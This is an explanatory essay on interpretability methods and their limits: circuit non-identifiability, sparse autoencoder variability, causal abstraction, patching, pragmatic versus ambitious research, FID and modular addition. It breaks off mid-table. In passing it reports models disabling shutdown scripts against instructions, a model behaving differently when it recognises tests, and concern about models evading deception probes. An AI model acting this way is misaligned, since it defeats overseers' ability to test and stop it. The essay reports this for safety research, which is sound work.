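A fully random network is a weak null model, though. It can't do the task, so almost anything specific to a working model will pass the comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other null models, such as shuffling the labels, randomising one block, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. The checkpoint seems especially useful for testing whether a structure appears together with the ability it is supposed to explain.

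### Some 45,000 explanations of one tiny network

Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't help if several explanations fit the trained network equally well, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this failure in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could work out "a or b" and "a and b", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second false. Or it could work out "a but not b" and "b but not a", then answer 1 if either is true. A mechanistic explanation should establish which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

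The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

One reason for the large number is that somebody has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Take a neuron that simply adds its two inputs:

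| Inputs | Activation | Counting anything above 0.5 as 1 | Counting anything above 1.5 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower cut-off and "and" with the higher one. There is no basis in the activations for choosing one cut-off over the other.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested the matches with the swaps used in causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. Swaps can distinguish between two methods of adding three numbers if the researcher has already fixed which neurons to test, but they are much less decisive when the researcher can search the whole network for neurons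 that fit a favoured algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that came from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem. A subnetwork passes the first test if it is sufficient for the task, so adding an unnecessary neuron to a valid circuit can produce another valid circuit. Arora and colleagues also checked whether the behaviour disappears when they disable the circuit, and a similar check would presumably remove many of the 85. But choosing only the smallest circuits still leaves more than one, and the 159 mappings had passed a stricter test.

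A network may also contain several of these mechanisms at once, as GPT-2 small does with its backup attention heads. In that case, a researcher who reports one circuit has given a true but incomplete explanation.

Another reply is that explanations at different levels don't have to compete, as with the training images and the internal signals behind the red stop sign. Méloux and colleagues accept this in general, but it doesn't help with their networks. Their 45,500 explanations all answer the same question at the same level of detail, and many disagree about which logical steps the same neurons perform. The researchers also point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Physicists accept both, so perhaps we shouldn't expect a unique explanation.

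We do not know how much of this applies to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though with no clear further fall beyond four functions. This gives some reason for optimism about language models, which have to do far more with their neurons than a network that only computes XOR. But they also have vastly more neurons in which to find alternative circuits. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

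### Two autoencoders, two lists of features

Searching for every possible explanation is impractical in a large model, but researchers can repeat an analysis and see whether the result changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

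They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise their overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, meaning they were at most about 45 degrees apart. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared. In a much smaller Pythia model, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, 42 per cent were shared.

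Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of longer words.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model and found that, on average, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the others. This share fell slowly with each new run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. If that trend continues, some features will always be unique to one run. That would count against the idea that each autoencoder finds a different part of a long list of real features, because additional runs should then gradually supply the missing matches.

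Agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. The low figures come from a popular design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activity agreed more, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. These results partly defend the method, but agreement is weak evidence that the features are real, because a method can make the same mistake every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, learning to reconstruct the activations can't reliably separate them without some further assumption. Every run might then merge them into one.

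Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as the complete list the model uses. This is compatible with most of the editing experiments on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion, where researchers only needed a feature that worked. It is harder to reconcile with the hope of mapping a whole network, because two maps of the same model could contain mostly different features.

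### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction, which compares the effects of swaps in a network and in a proposed algorithm, was meant to be a stricter standard than readable features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result depends heavily on how the researcher maps the algorithm onto the network.

In practice, researchers usually map a variable to a group of neurons or to certain directions in the activations. The definition doesn't require this. One can first pass a layer's activations $h$ through any reversible function $\varphi$, swap some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, and convert everything back:

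$h' = \varphi^{-1}\left(\text{swap}\left(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}), \ \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\right)\right)$

The network then continues from $h'$. A computer can train $\varphi$ until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough $\varphi$ can then identify each input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and store the value separately. After the swap, $\varphi$ finds activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. So $\varphi$ carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond a way to identify the input.

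The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer has activations capable of producing each answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These conditions seem mild for language models. The researchers showed that random transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, at least if one ignores numerical rounding.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so the researchers tested this on Pythia models. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. The two smallest trained models also largely matched it, even though they had never learned to do the task.

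In a separate task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one proposed algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer. Its score stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network does seem to retain the vector.

Their experiments also suggest a remedy. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have scored well on both. Testing on new cases is therefore worthwhile only if they differ from the training data in a way that would expose memorisation.

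The more common remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the score for a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's score looks much more like a measurement of the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

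Most of the circuits and features described so far rely on neurons or directions, so the theorem doesn't make them meaningless, but it does mean they depend on an assumption about how networks store information. Several studies have found concepts that some models store non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who restrict themselves to linear maps would miss these concepts, while those who drop the restriction need some other way to keep the map from performing the computation they attribute to the network.

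### Interventions that open an unused route

Activation patching can mislead even when it replaces only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output through a connection that the network doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For example, the first and third neurons could copy the input, while the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron's value plus twice the second's, so the first has no effect on it. A researcher then patches along the diagonal between the first two neurons, taking the value from a run with input 5 and putting it into a run with input 1.

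| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, first two neurons copied in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third neuron normally carries the input to the output, but the patch changes the output from 1 to 5, which makes it look as though the diagonal does. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is normally inactive. The patch activates the second neuron by mixing it with the first. Copying both neurons in full has no effect on the output, which shows that they don't normally carry the input to it.

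*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction in a feed-forward layer of a real model, again on the task with two names. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent.

Comparing a direction with the whole layer is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that another direction, which Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Looking for suspiciously large edits doesn't solve the problem either, since the edit in the example above moves the activations only half as far as the natural difference between the two runs. A better check is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch along what remains. In the example, only the second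 neuron remains, and since it is 0 in both runs, the effect vanishes.

Wu and others, whose method for finding directions was among those criticised, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that the directions are useful explanations because researchers can still use them to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side states what it wants an explanation for. This seems right but incomplete. Researchers can use the diagonal to change the output, but it gives the wrong answer about how the network produces 5 from an input of 5.

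The risk of finding a route that the network does not normally use is probably greatest in an automated search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search favours any route that works. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features by reconstructing activations or a layer's output, so their training favours unused routes less. But some experiments then multiply a feature by −60 or −80, and edits that large may well put a network into states it never reaches by itself.

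### Reporting all the explanations that fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network. A researcher would state three things in advance: which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

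$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\left(\text{network's answer to } q, \ e\text{'s answer to } q\right)$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. A question might be what the network would output if a certain neuron were set to zero. If even the best explanation has a large error, the allowed kinds are unsuitable. If several have the same lowest error, the researcher should report all of them, or at least the uncertainty, instead of whichever one the software happened to return.

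The paper separates two causes of such ties. With probes and sparse autoencoders, ties arise mostly because many descriptions fit the same recorded activations, and stricter limits on the allowed descriptions can help. Ties between circuits arise mostly because a network may have several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Stricter limits help less with circuits, and researchers need more varied interventions to tell the mechanisms apart. Asking fewer questions never helps, because it can only allow more explanations.

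Much of this is feasible even for large models. Repeating an analysis on random subsets of saved activations requires no new runs of the model, and shuffling labels requires no retraining of it. Listing all the circuits that fit is harder, because the exhaustive searches that revealed the problem worked only on tiny networks. A researcher studying a large model could report that two runs of the software gave different circuits, but could rarely know how many more there are.

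The proposal deliberately takes no position on whether a network has one true algorithm. Researchers who believe it does need evidence that rules out the alternatives, while those who only want to predict or steer the model can accept several explanations, provided that the explanations agree on the cases that matter. They may not agree, because explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well can lead to completely different predictions about new ones.

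## The case for judging interpretability by its practical use

Explanations that fit a network equally well may not be equally useful, and some researchers think usefulness is the better test. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main aim and now judges its work by whether it helps make advanced AI safe. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take this approach.

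### Why the team changed its aim

Nanda and his colleagues are disappointed with progress in reverse engineering, including their own, but they do not claim it is impossible. Sparse autoencoders still fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and the missing part isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Backup components, like the spare name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, make interventions hard to interpret. Models trained to be readable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems. Those systems also carry out long tasks with many rounds of reasoning and tool use, and the circuit behind one token explains very little of such a task.

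The team suspects that networks contain both readable structure, which accounts for the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Most successes so far concern the readable structure. If the team is right, people will have only a partial understanding for some time, so it makes sense to find out how much they can do with it.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs. The simplest kind is the difference between the activations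 on two contrasting prompts:

$v = h_A - h_B, \qquad h' = h - c \, v$

Here prompt A, unlike prompt B, would suggest a test, and $c$ sets the strength of the edit. The model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases when the vector was subtracted.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although Nanda's team at Google DeepMind says it would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this sort of steering easier. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened here.

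### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A proxy task is something researchers can measure on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress on a problem they can't yet study directly. In the Sonnet case, the eventual goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. A proxy can be badly chosen. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss any deception that matters.

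Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A proxy task can even be a single prediction. For example, if one direction in the activations causes a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Several of the interventions on FLUX.1 would count as proxy tasks by this standard.

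Nanda's team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations.

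The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could only speculate about the cause because it had no access to those models' internals.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team had already tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this work in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

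The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at one layer. The other probes used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected the sparse autoencoder probes to do better on the new prompts, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on new ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only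 about half the gap.

The problem arose partly because the autoencoders had lost information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. On familiar prompts the gap was only about 0.002, so testing on those alone would hardly have revealed the lost information.

Smith and colleagues were less sure afterwards that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the linear probe. People define "harmful intent", and the model may have no small set of features that corresponds to it. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to help clean the data. One autoencoder feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences,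 which presumably helped the linear probe.

Even this success may not need an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws in datasets, and that adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard ones gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

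### Steering a model towards a concept

Sparse autoencoders also did badly at controlling what a model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods for making two sizes of Gemma 2 bring a given concept into their answers, using sets of 500 concepts. If the concept is baseball and the instruction is to describe a good breakfast, the answer should still describe a breakfast. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

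$\text{score} = \dfrac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 1.5. A fluent answer about baseball that ignores a prompt about breakfast is rated 2, 0 and 2 and scores zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This matters because strong steering easily produces such answers.

Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Sparse autoencoders did worse than both.

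A partial rebuttal came in May 2026 from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. In their version of autoencoder steering, they set one feature's strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add back the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves

$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f) \, d_f$

where $z_f$ is the feature's original strength and $d_f$ its direction. Like a steering vector, this adds a multiple of one direction to the activations. So the benchmark tests whether the autoencoder supplies good directions with correct labels, and a wrong label can make a good direction look useless.

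Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. With these changes, the features performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. Even so, a prompt is still the practical choice for someone who only needs a model to mention a topic such as baseball.

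Their result suggests that bad labels and settings caused much of the original failure. The method loses part of the appeal of autoencoders, though, because the labels now come from data people have already tagged. It also keeps only the features that best match a tag and seem likely to affect the output, so someone looking for a particular concept may find no suitable feature.

### Whether a large model has a short explanation

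Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the problem lies in the complexity of large models as well as in the current tools. They compare these models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections, and a description of the parts may be too long to be useful even when the whole behaves in simple patterns.

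They also argue that an explanation a person can use has to fit in something like a paragraph, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter account must leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where safety failures are most likely. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

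This argument is good against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against explanations of single behaviours. Many of a model's parameters presumably store facts, and an account of how the model retrieves a fact doesn't have to list them all. One sentence can describe the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, and that description applies to texts on any subject. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because researchers rarely know in advance which cases their account will get wrong.

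Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change behaviour. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 fits this description fairly well. They object to explanations built up from neurons and circuits, and they go further than Nanda's team, which still regards ambitious reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

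### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after the essay by Nanda's team. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the combined results may be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a mechanistic account to do the same when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for instance when the model behaves well but might be scheming.

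He also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. In the Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, subtracting the vector changed how one model behaved in tests, but without knowing how the model uses that direction, nobody can say whether the same method will work on its successors.

Gao argues that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. One possible test replaces a feature's real activations with the values predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest proposed tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he sees progress on those. The 2022 account of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with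 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. His team's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the sparse models were trained to have simple circuits, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well researchers now understand ordinary models.

Other critics worry about what task scores reward. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that a field pursuing both understanding and better scores ends up neglecting understanding, and recommends committing to one or the other. On AxBench, for example, a method can get a perfect score without explaining anything about the model. Proxy tasks that involve making a prediction or finding a hidden goal are less open to this objection, though they can be flawed too. In the hidden-goal study, the researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious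 training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

Basic research may also prove useful in ways nobody could have planned. A commenter on the Google DeepMind essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, gives more recent cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For example, the discovery of attention heads that copy what followed an earlier word led to better versions of state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. These cases support curiosity-driven work, but they don't show that anyone needs a complete account of a network, since a partial finding was enough.

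Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should work this way but thinks too many already do. Its best example, the work of Lindsey's team, complicates its advice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and that his team explores freely until it understands what is going on. The essay responds that his team is unusually good at this and that most people should set themselves a deadline, ideally about two weeks.

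### Does partial understanding have to beat simpler tools?

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no person could hold a full account of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for reliable partial answers is already doing pragmatic work. The remaining dispute is whether a partial account is worth having while a prompt or a linear probe still works better.

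It seems fair to require a complicated method to beat a simple one on a task with a clear target, such as detecting harmful requests. This requirement makes less sense when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had no reason to train a probe for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they didn't expect the model to plan them. Nanda's team agrees and still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things.

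Some results from 2026 favour the more detailed methods. When Mazur and colleagues repeated their colour experiment on FLUX.1 dev, features chosen with an attribution graph clearly beat those chosen by co-activation. Pragmatists ask for this sort of advantage over a baseline, although the experiment compared only ways of choosing features and did not include rewording the prompt or fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues' circuits helped a classifier handle a new kind of data, which the autoencoder features in Smith and colleagues' test had failed to do. Cammarata's audit of neurons, the most optimistic result of the year for reverse engineering, measured how readable the neurons are but did not test whether the readings are useful.

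None of these experiments tests the situation that worries Gao most, where a model behaves well for reasons that its outputs don't reveal. Simple tools might fail there because a company that keeps adjusting a model until a probe stops detecting deception may end up with a model that deceives in a way the probe misses. Some supporters of ambitious work expect a deeper explanation of the model to be harder to evade, but they haven't yet shown this on a large model.

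## How a mechanistic account differs from a performance score

A model that behaves well for the wrong reasons can get the same performance score as one that behaves well for the right ones. Researchers have shown this most clearly in networks small enough to study in full.

### What common scores measure

The basic score for a language model is its next-token loss. A researcher runs the model on a text of $n$ tokens, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

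$L = -\dfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its average loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. A model that gave each token a probability of about 0.35 would have the same loss, so the average doesn't show which token was harder to predict or why.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. If a model gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, the answer counts as correct whether the model added the numbers or had memorized the answer.

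Images are harder to score because a prompt has no single right answer. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and others proposed in 2017, compares whole collections instead. A researcher passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs from a large labelled collection called ImageNet. Each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers from a late layer. The researcher then treats each set as a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), which concerns an older family of image generators, gives the distance between the two curves as

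$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_x - \mu_y \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_y - 2(\Sigma_x \Sigma_y)^{1/2}\right)$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower distance is better. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to

$(\mu_x - \mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x - \sigma_y)^2$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose that number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the real images, while the generator produces only −1 or +1, each half the time. The generated values also have a mean of 0, and their variance is 1 because both lie exactly 1 from the mean. The distance is therefore zero, although the generator never produces anything near 0, where real values are most common. If the number measured brightness, most real photographs would be of medium brightness and every generated one would be too dark or too bright. *FLD+* (2024) describes the same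 failure in many dimensions, with a single bell curve and a mixture of four.

### The faults of FID and what researchers use with it

This failure matters because, according to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), the Inception numbers for standard image collections do not pass statistical tests for whether they follow bell curves.

FID also depends on the number of images. Two samples from the same collection nearly always have slightly different means and covariances, so the estimated distance is above zero even when the true one is zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found that this upward bias was still strong with 10,000 images. The bias also varies between generators, so FID can rank two of them in the wrong order.

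FID can also improve when the images don't. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that the Inception features used to compute FID are very close to ImageNet classifications. They lowered FID substantially, without improving the images, by matching how often the classifier's top categories appeared in the generated and real sets. This can also happen by accident. FastGAN, a generator that used a network pretrained on ImageNet, got an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images as worse.

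Researchers still used Fréchet distances in 2025 and 2026, often with changes. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that replacing the Inception network can help, and uses a large study of human preferences to put the automatic scores in context. *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated images of human tissue, calculates the distance with networks trained on tissue images. It also reports precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images they cover. A generator that always produced the same realistic image of a dog would have high precision and low recall. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the distance into contributions from separate directions and names what each direction represents, using some of the same tools as interpretability research.

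These changes make the scores better measures of image quality. They still don't show how a generator made the images.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the best-studied case of different mechanisms producing equal performance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums that wrap around to 0 at 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

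The network adds by rotation, in three steps:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number $a$ becomes $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point for their sum, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

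On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers can get almost the same score. If $k$ is 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

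Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's outputs. Removing the part that came from any one of the five circles raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly hurting the network's performance.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found that some similar networks add differently. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. The table shows where the midpoint falls on an ordinary clock.

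| Numbers | Sum | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 2 | 210° | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

All three pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints at 30 or 210 degrees, which are on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. When two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, so the method fails. If the addition wraps round at an odd number, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites still cause trouble.

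The two methods give the answer $c$ different scores:

$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \dfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The Pizza network's attention didn't depend on the input, while the Clock network had ordinary attention.

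Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by leaving each network only one circle. The Pizza network then got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. A complete Pizza network uses several circles in parallel, and each covers sums that another gets wrong, so the network can still add accurately. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show which method a network uses.

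Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two mechanisms or one depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. That description may be better for comparing many networks, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed one.

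*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model trained to add numbers shown as images also used periodic features. The analysis covers a simplified case with a single denoising step, so it doesn't show how such a computation would develop over many steps.

### A mechanism that forms before the test score improves

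Nanda and colleagues used the same task to study grokking, a delayed improvement that other researchers first reported in 2022. The network quickly got all its training sums right but did badly on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its test accuracy then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Judged by its test results alone, the network seemed to have changed little for most of those 10,000 passes.

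Knowing which circles the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues defined two new measures and calculated them throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that came from those circles. For the excluded loss, they removed those parts and checked how well the network still did on its training sums. The two measures and the ordinary test loss showed three phases:

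| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises the training sums |
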